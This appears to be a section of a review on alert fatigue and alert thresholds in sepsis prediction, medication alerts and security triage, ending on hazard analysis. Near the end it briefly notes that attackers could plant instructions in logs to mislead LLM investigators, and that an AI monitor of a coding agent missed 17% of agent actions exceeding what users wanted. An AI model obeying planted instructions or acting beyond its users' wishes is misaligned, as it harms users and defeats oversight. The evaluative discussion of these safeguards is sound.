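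There is no agreed figure for how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case of sepsis. Rogers, Boussina and colleagues, in *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, ran simulations in which a missed case cost 17 to 27 times as much as a false alarm. In the worked example, the lower threshold is better across this whole range, but at 17 the margin is only 207 to 206. A hospital could reasonably argue for either threshold, even before considering how staff respond.

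### What the rule assumes about response

A true alert brings its full benefit only if someone acts on it. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that the net benefit calculation assumes someone does. In their example, every man above the threshold has a biopsy and no man below it does. They note that in practice an anxious doctor might recommend a biopsy to a man at low risk, and they suggest also studying how a model changes decisions and outcomes.

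The best threshold doesn't always change when staff ignore some alerts. If staff act on 60% of alerts wherever the threshold is set, and dismissing an alert has no downside, the benefits and downsides of alerting both fall by 40%, so the same threshold remains best. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) shows this for weather warnings.

But dismissing an alert does cost something, because somebody has to read it first. Call this cost D, and let r be the share of alerts that staff act on. An alert is then worth raising if:

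r × [p × B − (1 − p) × C] > D

Suppose acting on a true alert does 19 times as much good as acting on a false one does harm, and the time spent reading any alert does a fifth as much harm as acting on a false one. If staff act on every alert, the alert threshold should be a 6% risk. If they act on half, it should be 7%, and if they act on a fifth, it should be 10%. Staff who ignore most alerts should therefore get fewer of them, even if raising the threshold would not lead them to act on a larger share.

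Rogers and colleagues' simulations assumed that physicians followed alerts at fixed rates between 50% and 100%. The simulations can estimate how much value is lost when physicians ignore alerts, but because the rates were fixed, they can't show what happens if a low threshold causes physicians to ignore alerts.

### When more alerts mean less response

Laboratory and clinical studies described earlier suggest that people often respond less when alerts are more numerous or less likely to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that staff act on 50% of alerts at the lower threshold and 80% at the higher one. They then act on 160 of the 320 true alerts at the lower threshold and 192 of the 240 at the higher one. Staff respond to 32 more patients with sepsis at the higher threshold, even though the software flags 80 fewer. If they can't tell true alerts from false ones, they also respond to fewer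 false alerts at the higher threshold, 461 compared with 960.

The two thresholds lead to the same number of responses to sepsis when:

response at lower threshold × 320 = response at higher threshold × 240

The higher threshold flags 240 patients with sepsis and the lower one flags 320, so the break-even ratio is 240 ÷ 320, or 0.75. Staff will respond to more patients with sepsis at the lower threshold only if their response rate there is more than 75% of the rate at the higher threshold. If they act on 80% of alerts at the higher threshold, they would have to act on more than 60% at the lower one. The break-even ratio equals the ratio of the two sensitivities, 60% ÷ 80%, so a hospital can calculate it without knowing its base rate.

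The break-even ratio of 0.75 favors the lower threshold because it ignores the burden of responding to false alerts. Suppose the benefit of responding to one true alert equals the burden of responding to 19 false ones, and staff respond equally often to both kinds. The break-even ratio then rises to 0.96, and a fall in the response rate from 80% to 76% would be enough to make the lower threshold worse. If the benefit equals the burden of only nine false alerts, the higher threshold is better even if the response rate doesn't fall. Staff who can distinguish true alerts from false ones, as the TREWS clinicians partly could, would do better at the lower threshold than these figures suggest.

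Under the standard rule, the only downside of a false alert is the time and treatment spent on it. When staff response depends on the positive predictive value (PPV) or the number of alerts, each false alert also makes staff a little less likely to act on all the others.

Roulston and Smith worked out how alert fatigue changes the best threshold. They begin with Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Sending six villagers to help for an hour costs about $60, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total, so by the standard rule the boy should call for help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his calls could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false calls.

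Roulston and Smith assumed that the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, so a forecaster who warns at a 30% risk gets 30% compliance. They also assumed that every forecast probability is equally common and that taking action costs very little compared with the loss it prevents. The standard rule would put the threshold near zero, but almost nobody would then comply. A higher threshold raises compliance but leaves more events without a warning. If the threshold is p, the loss avoided is proportional to p × (1 − p²), which is largest when p is about 58%. This happens to be close to the 60% threshold that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather.

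With users who were more tolerant of false alarms, the best threshold was about 30% when the standard rule gave 1%, and using it cut the average cost by more than half. The reduction was below 5% when users were very intolerant and confident forecasts were rare, because such users respond only to near-certain warnings and few could be issued. High-risk scores are also rare for sepsis, so a hospital whose staff already distrust nearly every alert may gain little from raising the threshold.

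All these results depend on response curves that Roulston and Smith chose for convenience. They say the real relationship between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood and may depend on how many false alarms people have had recently. The best threshold would then change over time.

### When staff run out of time

Staff may also respond to fewer alerts because they lack time, even if they trust every alert. Suppose they can check 1,120 alerts for every 10,000 patients the hospital admits. The lower threshold produces 2,240 alerts, so they can check only half, and if they do so in no particular order, they find about 160 of the 320 true ones. At the higher threshold, they can check all 816 alerts and find all 240 true ones. If a true alert is worth 19 false ones, the time limit reduces the lower threshold's net benefit from 219 to 109 and leaves the higher threshold's at 210. *Assessing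 the net benefit of machine learning models*, by Singh, Shah and Vickers, provides a method for calculating net benefit under such limits.

The lower threshold would do better if staff could check patients in order of risk. The first 816 patients they checked would be the same ones the higher threshold flags, and the next 304 would include about 17 more with sepsis, bringing the total with sepsis to 257. In practice, alerts arrive throughout the day, and a nurse can rank only the ones that are waiting.

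*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a more complicated case, in which some people also get help without an alert. In its example, 100 people would benefit from a service to different degrees, and software ranks them perfectly by how much they would benefit. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for the service, or 60% if the software flags them. Flagging the top 40 leads to 30 requests on average, 24 from flagged people and 6 from the rest.

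If the service has room for 40 people, flagging 40 leaves 10 places empty, and the best choice is to flag 60. If it has room for only 10, the best choice is about 30, even though this leads to 25 requests. Flagging nobody would produce exactly 10 requests, but from people with only average need. Flagging the top 30 makes the places more likely to go to those who need them most, even when the service picks among the requests at random.

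In this example, flagging too few people loses much more of the possible benefit than flagging too many. With 40 places, flagging 40 people instead of 60 loses about a fifth of it. With 10 places, flagging 40 instead of 30 loses about 1%.

In a simulation that Chan and colleagues based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds achieved up to 40% less benefit than the best threshold. A model with an AUROC of 0.806 also did up to 22.8% better than one with an AUROC of 0.826 when each used its own best threshold. However, Chan and colleagues assume in their main model that an alert changes behaviour by the same amount however many other alerts there are. If clinicians respond less as alerts increase, the best threshold is probably higher than they calculate.

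Hospitals can also set limits directly. Ratigan and colleagues add two lines to the ROC curve, one for the lowest acceptable PPV and one for the largest number of alerts that staff can handle. The hospital picks the lowest-cost threshold that meets both limits. They cite a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea, whose median minimum acceptable PPV for a warning system was 28.5%. At a base rate of 4%, meeting that minimum requires a sensitivity at least 9.6 times the false positive rate. In the worked example, the higher threshold just meets this requirement with a ratio of 10, while the lower threshold falls short with a ratio of 4.

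Survey responses may not match behavior, though. Nurses in San Diego answered about 94% of COMPOSER alerts at a PPV of 20.1%. A strict minimum would also reject a threshold with a PPV of 28% but allow one with 29%, although staff would probably treat the two much the same.

*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that intensive care units agree on an "alert budget" before developers train a model. In its illustrative example, a 20-bed unit that scores each patient six times a day produces 120 scores a day. If staff will accept at most two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be useful (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of at least 33%), the system can raise an alert on no more than 1.7% of scores. Agreeing on a budget doesn't guarantee that a suitable threshold exists, because the model may not reach that PPV at any useful sensitivity.

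Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, agreed on a threshold with clinicians before its Advance Alert Monitor went live at two hospitals. The system estimates the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes a working group that weighed sensitivity against workload and chose a threshold of 8% risk. Under the cost-ratio rule, this implies that one true alert justifies up to 11.5 false ones. At that threshold, specificity was about 98% and sensitivity only about 25%. The number needed to evaluate was 10 to 12, which clinicians considered acceptable.

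### Why one hospital's threshold may not suit another

Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases with version 2 of the Epic model required a threshold of 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alerts at Michigan's.

One likely reason is that each health system had trained the model further on its own patients, so the same score may stand for a different risk at each. The patients differed too. Ranking the four sites by the share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department gives the same order, from 39% at Michigan to 72% at Emory, though with only four sites the match could be a coincidence. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before admission than sepsis that develops during a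 hospital stay, and they recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients.

Hospitals with the same sensitivity can still have very different false alert burdens. At 60% sensitivity, staff got about three false alerts for each true one at Oregon and almost seven at Michigan. If a true alert is worth the same at both hospitals, they probably shouldn't aim for the same sensitivity.

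The same argument applies to groups of patients within a hospital. Rogers and colleagues estimated that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid an average of about $24,000 more for patients with sepsis than for similar patients without it, and up to $85,000 more in some diagnostic groups. They therefore chose a separate threshold for each of 16 groups. At the Boston hospitals described earlier, a single threshold produced far more false alerts among older patients. A higher threshold for them would reduce those alerts, but the hospital would then wait for stronger signs of sepsis in the patients who get it most often.

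### Whether to favour sensitivity

The usual argument for a low threshold is that a missed case of sepsis can be fatal, while a false alert takes a few minutes to check. A nurse can identify a false alert by examining the patient, but nothing prompts anyone to examine a patient the system has missed. A low threshold can also give earlier warning, because a rising score crosses it sooner. Epic made this point in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review after a study found that its first sepsis model was slower than simpler scores. The company said the researchers had used a higher threshold than most of its customers use.

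Wickens and Colcombe also favoured a low threshold, after the student pilots in their experiments did better with more false alerts and fewer misses. At the lower threshold, the alert caught 91% of conflicts and had a false positive rate of 47%. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were on a conflicting course, so most alerts were still true. With the same two rates and a base rate of 4%, about 7% of alerts would be true, so the result gives little support to a low threshold for sepsis.

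One argument for a higher threshold is that patients without an alert still receive ordinary care. At Kaiser Permanente, staff could call for help in the usual ways whether or not a patient had an alert. The benefit of a true alert is therefore only what it adds to the care the patient would have had anyway. It may add very little if doctors have already noticed the sepsis, as they often had in the US trial described earlier. False alerts also take time away from other patients and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

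Kaiser Permanente's results show that a system can miss most events and still be useful. Kaiser Permanente introduced the Advance Alert Monitor at 21 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and February 2019. Kaiser Permanente (2020) reports that mortality was 16% lower among 15,487 patients who reached the alert threshold than among 28,462 comparison patients who would have triggered an alert if the system had been running. But no hospital in this comparison tried a lower threshold, which might have saved more lives. The hospitals also had rapid response nurses to assess flagged patients, so a ward without them may not benefit as much from the same threshold.

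The choice of threshold depends largely on the patients whom only the lower one flags. Some may have a mild illness that an alert would do little to change. Others may have sepsis without the typical signs, and they could gain the most from an alert. But the TREWS clinicians tended to dismiss alerts for patients without those signs, so a low threshold may flag them without getting them treated, unless staff have a quick way to investigate.

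### Evidence from changing thresholds in practice

A hospital could settle much of this by running a model at two thresholds and counting the true alerts that staff act on at each. There is little published evidence on how staff response changes with the threshold. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) noted in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* that many studies had changed hospital alarms' default settings, but none had measured nurses' combined workload from patient care and alarms and related it to how often they responded.

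The laboratory results fall on both sides of the break-even ratio of 0.75. In the chemical plant experiments, when people couldn't check alarms, their response rate at a PPV of 10% was less than 0.2 times the rate at 70%. When people could check quickly, they dealt with nearly every alarm even at a low PPV, so lowering the threshold would have caused few extra missed faults.

The New York primary care records suggest that adding one reminder per visit would only slightly change the total number a clinician accepts. If extra reminders caused the whole 30% drop in the acceptance rate, a typical clinician who received one more per visit would accept about 0.56 reminders per visit instead of 0.61.

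An intensive care unit began using software that helps nurses choose suitable alarm limits for each patient's monitor. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* surveyed the nurses before and after the change. The share who reported that nobody had responded to an alarm when a patient needed urgent attention fell from 43.9% to 25.0%. This is consistent with fewer useless alarms making nurses more responsive. However, the survey relied on nurses' memories, and the study had no comparison unit. Nurses also reported spending as much time on unnecessary alarms as before, a median of 20 minutes per patient per shift.

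Other programmes have looked mainly at the number of alerts. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* used past data from patients who measure their own health at home, and estimated that small increases in the thresholds would remove many alerts while affecting only a few that needed clinical action. Because this was a calculation, not a live change, it can't show whether nurses would have responded better to the remaining alerts.

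Staff who monitored cancer patients' symptoms repeatedly changed their alert thresholds after the system went live, according to *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings*. They reviewed alert rates on a dashboard and found, for example, that many patients reported pain the day after surgery. Clinicians considered this normal, so the team stopped certain questions from raising alerts in the first few days after surgery. A dashboard can show that a rule fires too often, but a hospital also needs to track responses to true alerts to find out whether a new threshold helps more patients.

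## Which changes reduce alert burden without losing true alerts?

Raising the threshold reduces alerts but loses some true ones. In the worked example, the higher threshold removes 1,424 of the 2,240 alerts, including 80 of the 320 true ones. Another change would be better if it lost fewer than 80 true alerts for the same reduction, or if it led staff to act on more of the true alerts that remain.

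Few studies check whether a change both reduces alerts and keeps the true ones. Most count alerts, or use past data to test how well software separates true alerts from false ones. Only a few record what people did with the remaining alerts. The largest hospital studies measure deaths, which matter more than how people respond to alerts but can't show which part of a programme helped.

### Removing and tiering medication alerts

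A hospital can switch off a medication rule altogether, or suppress its alerts when the patient's record suggests they are irrelevant. Masud and colleagues estimate that the Alabama hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts, which is 53,000 to 71,000 alerts a year.

The lower figure is much safer because it covers only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The higher figure adds about 18,000 alerts for patients who had received the drug only before the allergy was recorded. That earlier dose may have caused the reaction that led to the allergy record, so suppressing these alerts could hide some of the most important ones. The estimate comes from past records, so it can't show whether prescribers would pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

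Override rates are a poor guide to which rules to remove. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but most of the allergy overrides were appropriate and most of the kidney ones were not. A hospital that switched off every rule with an override rate above 75% would lose both kinds of alert. It would do better to first have reviewers check a sample of each rule's overrides.

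Tiering keeps the alerts but interrupts people less for minor risks. The most serious alerts block the order, less serious ones interrupt the prescriber but let them continue, and the least serious appear on the screen as information. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions, only one of which tiered its alerts.

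Prescribers accepted all of the most severe alerts at the tiered centre and 34% at the other. The 100% rate is little evidence of attention, because the tiered system did not let prescribers continue with the order. The acceptance rates for moderately severe alerts, 29% at the tiered centre and 10% at the other, are better evidence because prescribers could override these alerts at both centres.

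This study measured responses to alerts, which most studies of alert reduction do not. But it counted accepted alerts without judging which ones should have been accepted, and the two centres may have differed in other ways.

Tiering also depends on correct severity grades. If a dangerous interaction has a low grade, prescribers may never notice the message. Wrongly blocking an order can be just as harmful. In the trial described earlier, this delayed an antibiotic for some patients who needed it.

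### Alerts that show how likely the event is

A graded alert shows staff how likely an event is, whereas a tier usually reflects how serious it would be. The two sepsis thresholds could define two grades. A "likely" alert would cover the 816 patients above the higher threshold, 29% of whom have sepsis, and a "possible" alert would cover the other 1,424, 5.6% of whom have it.

Grading the alerts leaves their number at 2,240 but helps staff decide which to check first. If they check every "likely" alert and half of the "possible" ones, they make 1,528 checks and find about 280 of the 320 patients with sepsis. The same number of checks on ungraded alerts, in no particular order, would find about 218.

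The best evidence that people use grades this way comes from the laboratory. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey gave participants a second task to do while they responded to alarms. Some had an ordinary alarm system, and others had one that showed how likely each alarm was to be true. Those with the graded alarms complied with alerts more often and did better at both tasks. When participants could also check the alarms, those with ordinary alarms did worse on the second task, while those with graded alarms did not. (The plant experiments described earlier told participants the overall reliability of the system, but gave them no way to rank one alarm above another.)

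Duke University Hospital already uses graded alerts in its Sepsis Watch system, which predicts whether emergency patients will develop sepsis within four hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that each patient has a coloured card, which is black if the patient already meets the sepsis criteria and red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low risk. Nurses review the charts of patients with black or red cards. One nurse said the colours gave an idea of the situation at a glance, but the study did not test whether they changed anyone's response.

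True alerts with a low grade are most at risk. In the worked example, 80 patients with sepsis would have a "possible" alert, and busy staff might reasonably leave those until last. If the software gives low scores to patients without typical signs, it would draw attention away from the patients whom doctors are already most likely to miss.

### Sending alerts to a dedicated team

A hospital can also send alerts to people whose job is to check them, instead of to ward staff. Kaiser Permanente did this with its Advance Alert Monitor, keeping alerts from ward staff specifically to minimise alert fatigue (Escobar, 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*).

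Specially trained nurses monitored the alerts remotely. When a patient's risk reached the threshold, one of them read the chart and contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assessed the patient and called the patient's physician, who could start treatment, arrange a move to intensive care or request an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then followed the case to make sure staff completed each step.

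The system produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 175 ward patients would have about five a day. Escobar reports the system's sensitivity as 49%, about twice the figure in the earlier description of the pilot, perhaps because the two sources count cases differently.

The 16% lower mortality described earlier (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%) is evidence for the programme as a whole, but it can't show how much hiding the alerts contributed. The main analysis excluded the two pilot hospitals, where clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard. The programme also needed rapid response nurses on duty at all hours with no regular patients. A hospital that sent the same alerts to nurses who already had a full workload would shift the burden to them without reducing it.

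RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey health system, uses fewer steps. Its software calculates the Epic Deterioration Index, a score for the risk of serious decline, every 15 minutes. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the flagship hospital adjusted the alerts because they were oversensitive, then set three levels: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59 and red from 60. The hospital decided to send alerts to the rapid response team instead of the attending physician or bedside nurse.

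Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published an evaluation of the programme in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the evaluation covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The death rate fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% after it. Rapid response teams were active in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

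The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw data and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. Differences between the patients therefore explain some of the improvement, and other changes over the same period may explain more. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications.

The rise in activations is this evaluation's closest measure of response to alerts. It suggests that the notifications prompted action, but it doesn't show which patients needed the team. Most high-risk stays still had no activation. In some of them, the team may have made a quick check that didn't count as an activation, and in others nobody may have responded.

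Another study of the same score counted activations of the rapid response team as a bad outcome. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covered 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where an alert prompted nurses and physicians to assess the patient together. With the alert, the risk of an activation, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower. The alert was meant to help ward staff treat patients early enough that they would not need the team. Whether a rise in activations is a good result can therefore depend on who receives the alert.

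This study used regression discontinuity, a stronger design than a before-and-after comparison. It compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who are about as sick but have no alert. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the alert and the response to it are the likely cause. The result comes from four general medicine units and applies mainly to patients near the threshold. It suggests that a dedicated team isn't essential if ward staff have a clear joint procedure.

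Interviews at Duke show that alerts can still disrupt physicians' work when a team passes them on. A Sepsis Watch nurse reviews a chart, then phones the emergency physician in charge. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of these nurses and seven physicians in early 2019. The nurses liked the system, but the physicians were less enthusiastic. One physician said that every call was "completely disruptive to workflow", and was even less helpful when it contained nothing new. Another had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call about an hour later, when the physician had obviously already thought of infection.

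The nurses filtered out many false alerts, but they phoned physicians about each of the rest, and a phone call is harder to ignore than an icon. They found it hard to press physicians they had never met, and sometimes waited an hour or two to reach one who was busy with an emergency. Some delayed calling until the chart contained more information, which shortened the early warning. But one physician compared the nurses to air traffic controllers who collect the information and pass it to the right people.

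The interviews can't show how often a nurse screened out a true alert or a physician ignored one. Four of the 15 participants had also helped design the system.

### Silencing repeat alerts

Duke also has a system that looks for adults whose condition is worsening and updates its predictions every 20 minutes. According to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute, once the system pages staff about a patient, it sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. One page can therefore replace as many as 18.

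Silencing cuts the number of alerts much more than it improves accuracy, as the earlier example of two patients shows. Patient A, who never had sepsis, and patient B, who did, set off 20 hourly alerts between them, four of them true. With an eight-hour silence, patient A sets off two alerts and patient B sets off one false and one true. Alerts fall by 80%, but the PPV rises only from 20% to 25%, because silencing removes repeats of true alerts as well as false ones.

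Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated an eight-hour silence with version 2 of the Epic sepsis model at four health systems. Alerts fell substantially, but the PPV stayed low and the number needed to evaluate stayed high. They recommend silencing to reduce the burden but note that it can't make the alerts more accurate.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the same silencing at the hospitals near Boston and found that it lowered the AUROC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The two studies' findings are compatible because one measured how many alerts remained and the other measured how well the remaining alerts matched the onset of sepsis.

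Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alerts were blocking later true ones. Suppose a nurse in San Diego sees a COMPOSER alert at 1pm, examines the patient and correctly answers that there is no sign of infection. The system then can't send another alert until 9pm. The patient gets worse that afternoon and develops sepsis at 7pm. COMPOSER predicts sepsis within four hours, so the 1pm alert was too early to count as true. An alert after 3pm would have counted, but the system was still silenced.

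Silencing a system after it alerts is most likely to block a useful second alert when alerts cluster early in a stay. At the Boston hospitals, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Most of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, so an alert soon after arrival would silence the system for much of the time when a second one would be most useful.

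A shorter silence avoids the worst case if it is no longer than the period the model predicts. Any alert that comes too early to be true will then stop blocking others before sepsis begins, and the system can alert again if the score is still high. But the warning may be very short. With an eight-hour silence and an eight-hour prediction period, a false alert at noon could delay the next alert until 8pm, half an hour before sepsis begins.

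The fall to 0.53 may also exaggerate the loss. If a true alert silences the system for the next seven hourly predictions, and each of those counts as a miss, the AUROC falls even though staff already know about the patient. The loss is real only if staff dismissed the alert or forgot about it. Nobody was shown the model's scores, so it is unknown whether staff would have done either. Wong and colleagues did not measure responses either. The high response rate in San Diego suggests that staff can stay attentive when a system uses silencing, but no hospital has compared responses to true alerts with and without silencing.

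A hospital could lower the risk by resuming alerts early if a patient's score rises sharply. According to Rutgers Health, RWJBarnabas is already studying alerts for rapidly rising scores, although its aim is to intervene sooner.

### Risk-based alerting in security

With risk-based alerting, each alert adds to a risk score for the computer or user involved, and an analyst investigates only when that score is high enough. One security operations centre that adopted it reported that its share of true alerts rose from 7% to 33%, and another reported that its share of false alerts fell from 78% to 48%. Others reported 80% fewer alerts, or even 800 times fewer. But a centre can achieve such figures while losing true alerts without knowing it.

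Uetz and colleagues carried out the first systematic test, published in September 2026. They turned the method into a ranking, so that analysts could start with the riskiest alert and work down the list until they ran out of time. This also let the researchers evaluate every possible threshold at once. They tested five signs that an alert might belong to an attack:

| Sign of an attack | Reasoning | Average AUROC alone |
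|---|---|---|
| Several different rules match on one computer within an hour | An attack has several steps, while a faulty program usually sets off the same rule repeatedly | 0.87 |
| Many alerts on one computer within a minute | Attacks often cause bursts of activity | 0.81 |
| The rule has a high severity level | The rule's author considered the activity dangerous | 0.72 |
| The alerts do not recur at regular intervals | Harmless automatic jobs often run on a schedule | 0.57 |
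| This type of alert is rare that day | Attacks differ from normal activity | 0.48 |

The researchers scored each alert on all five and combined the scores into a weighted average. They evaluated each of their eight datasets with weights derived from the other seven, to avoid fitting the weights to the test data. The combined ranking had an average AUROC of 0.92. Ranking by severity, a simple method that many SOCs probably use, averaged 0.72 and was close to chance on three datasets. Tiers based only on a rule's severity could therefore put many true alerts at the bottom of the list.

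The combined ranking also worked well where true alerts were rare. The next table shows how many true alerts analysts would find by reviewing only the top 10% of alerts in the two datasets with the lowest base rates. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Dataset | All alerts | True alerts | Found when ranked by severity | Found with the combined ranking | PPV among reviewed alerts with the combined ranking |
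|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS Suricata | 9,186 | 44 | 28.6 | 43 | about 5% |
| DEDALE Sigma | 1,819 | 51 | 7.7 | 50 | about 27% |

In each dataset, the combined ranking would cut the number of alerts to review by 90% and lose one true alert. No other remedy in this section does as well on both measures. But about 19 of every 20 remaining alerts in the first dataset would be false.

These results require a delay because the software scores each alert using what happened both before and after it. With a one-hour window, the final score takes 30 minutes. The two weakest signs use a full day, which would mean a 12-hour delay, although they work about as well with past alerts alone. When the researchers used only earlier alerts for all five signs, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely better than ranking by severity. Uetz and colleagues describe this drop as manageable for centres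 that need immediate results, but it varied a lot between datasets. The AUROC stayed at 0.97 for the AIT-ADS data in the table and fell to 0.60 for the DEDALE data.

A half-hour delay may be acceptable when an intruder spends days in a network, but it matters more when an attack moves quickly. A centre could give each alert a provisional score immediately and update it as more alerts arrive, though analysts might then have to look at the same alert twice.

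The test data were also easier than real life in some respects. Only one dataset came from a company's network, and the researchers simulated the attack on it. The others came from test networks with simulated users, and four of the eight lasted less than two hours. True alerts made up about 0.5% to 98% of alerts, depending on the dataset, whereas at the Illinois centre described earlier only 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks.

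In the attacks at that centre, the server that set off 1,100 alerts in a few hours would have ranked near the top. The internal account that was mining Bitcoin set off only one relevant alert, so looking for many or varied alerts would not have helped find it. An attacker who knew about the ranking could also try to avoid a high rank by leaving long gaps between steps, but Uetz and colleagues expect this to work only partly, because a single step often sets off several rules.

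The study shows that true alerts can stay near the top of a much shorter list. No analysts took part, so it does not show whether they would recognise those alerts. The researchers acknowledge that analysts might distrust the ranking and keep checking low-ranked alerts, and they call for studies with real users.

### AI triage

In AI triage, software also decides which alerts to close. Ndichu and colleagues say the usual aim is to suppress as many alerts as possible while missing no more than a tolerable share of true ones, typically less than 2% in working systems.

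That limit applies to alerts, so it may not prevent missed attacks. An attack that sets off 1,100 alerts will still be visible if the software suppresses 2% of them, but one that sets off a single alert will be missed if the software suppresses it.

The survey lists several systems that researchers tested on data from working organisations. Ban and colleagues' 2021 system caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts, and their 2023 system cut false positives by 53%. Another system, DeepCASE, groups alerts that follow similar sequences of events so that an analyst can label a whole group at once. It cut analysts' workload by about 90%.

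DeepCASE reportedly underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases, but that figure can be misleading when attacks are rare. If 0.01% of cases are attacks, a system could miss a tenth of them and still underestimate the risk in only 0.001% of cases. The share of true alerts missed is a much better measure, but it depends on knowing which alerts were true, and those labels often come from analysts who may have closed some true alerts by mistake.

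Large language models can investigate an alert instead of only sorting it. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov gave four models a vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", and half an hour of logs from a web server. One version of the logs showed an attacker trying to guess passwords and break in, and the other showed no harmful activity.

In each investigation, a model first chose searches to run on the logs, and ordinary software ran them. The model then summarised the results and gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. It could also trigger one more round of searches. With these steps, the models identified the attack in 81% to 100% of runs. When they were given only the alert and an overview of the logs, none of them identified it in any of 100 runs.

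The next table shows the missed attacks and the work saved. An analyst would have to look at any run the model did not call benign.

| Model | Attack runs wrongly closed as benign | Harmless runs closed as benign | Harmless runs left for an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3% | 85% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% |

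GPT-5-mini labeled every attack malicious but every harmless run uncertain, so it would have closed no runs. Its notes might still have saved analysts some time. Claude 3 Haiku had the best balance, missing no attacks and closing 89% of the harmless runs.

These percentages are much less certain than you might expect from 100 runs, because each model investigated the same two sets of logs every time. The test shows how consistent a model is on one case, not how often it would miss attacks in general. The attack was also fairly obvious, with 286 failed logins for a single user. But all four models are small and cheap, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Eilertsen and colleagues also warn that an attacker could plant instructions in the logs to mislead the model.

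Suppose a security operations center (SOC) gets 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are true, and its software performs like Qwen3 in this test. The software would close about 8,500 alerts and leave analysts with about 1,500, including almost all of the true ones. That is a large improvement, but analysts would still have more than 150 alerts to review for each true one.

Someone also has to check the software for mistakes. Of those 8,500 closed alerts, an average of 0.3 are true alerts closed wrongly, or about one in 28,000. Before triage, one alert in 1,000 was true, so true alerts are about 28 times as rare among the closed ones. Few people could stay attentive while checking decisions that are almost always right, and those who stopped checking would usually miss nothing. In the plant experiments, people who could check a green light almost never did when nearly all green lights were correct.

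So part of the human problem does move to checking the triage. Analysts no longer have to keep responding to a stream of false alerts (compliance), but they have to decide how far to trust the software when it raises no alert (reliance). Random checks are a poor way to decide this because misses are so rare. A SOC could instead run simulated attacks, like those the Illinois centre paid for, and count how many of the resulting alerts the software closes.

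Ndichu and colleagues found few tests of AI triage in working security operations centers. A fair test would compare how many true alerts analysts acted on with and without the software, and would also count any true alerts the software closed.

AI coding agents present a similar choice, because they ask for permission before running commands or changing files, and a user who sees many prompts may approve them without reading. Anthropic reported in a 2026 engineering post that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. Like a high override rate, this is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests were probably harmless. To reduce the number of prompts, the company introduced a mode in which another AI model screens the agent's actions. In a small test on real agent actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the screening missed 17%. It would be better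 than asking the user only if a tired user would have approved more of those same actions.

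## How do hazard analyses account for alert burden?

Before a hospital installs an alert, or changes one in the ways just described, it can try to work out how patients might come to harm. Engineers call this hazard analysis and have long used it for passenger planes and nuclear power plants.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as untreated sepsis. A cause is anything that contributes to the hazard, and a safeguard is anything that makes the hazard less likely or less harmful. Residual risk is the risk that remains when all the safeguards are in place.

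A sepsis alert is a safeguard because it prompts staff to examine a patient they might have overlooked. But it works only if staff respond, and false alerts can make them less likely to. Analysts who look only at the software could miss this effect and conclude that the alert is safe because it appears when it should.

### False alerts in failure mode and effects analysis

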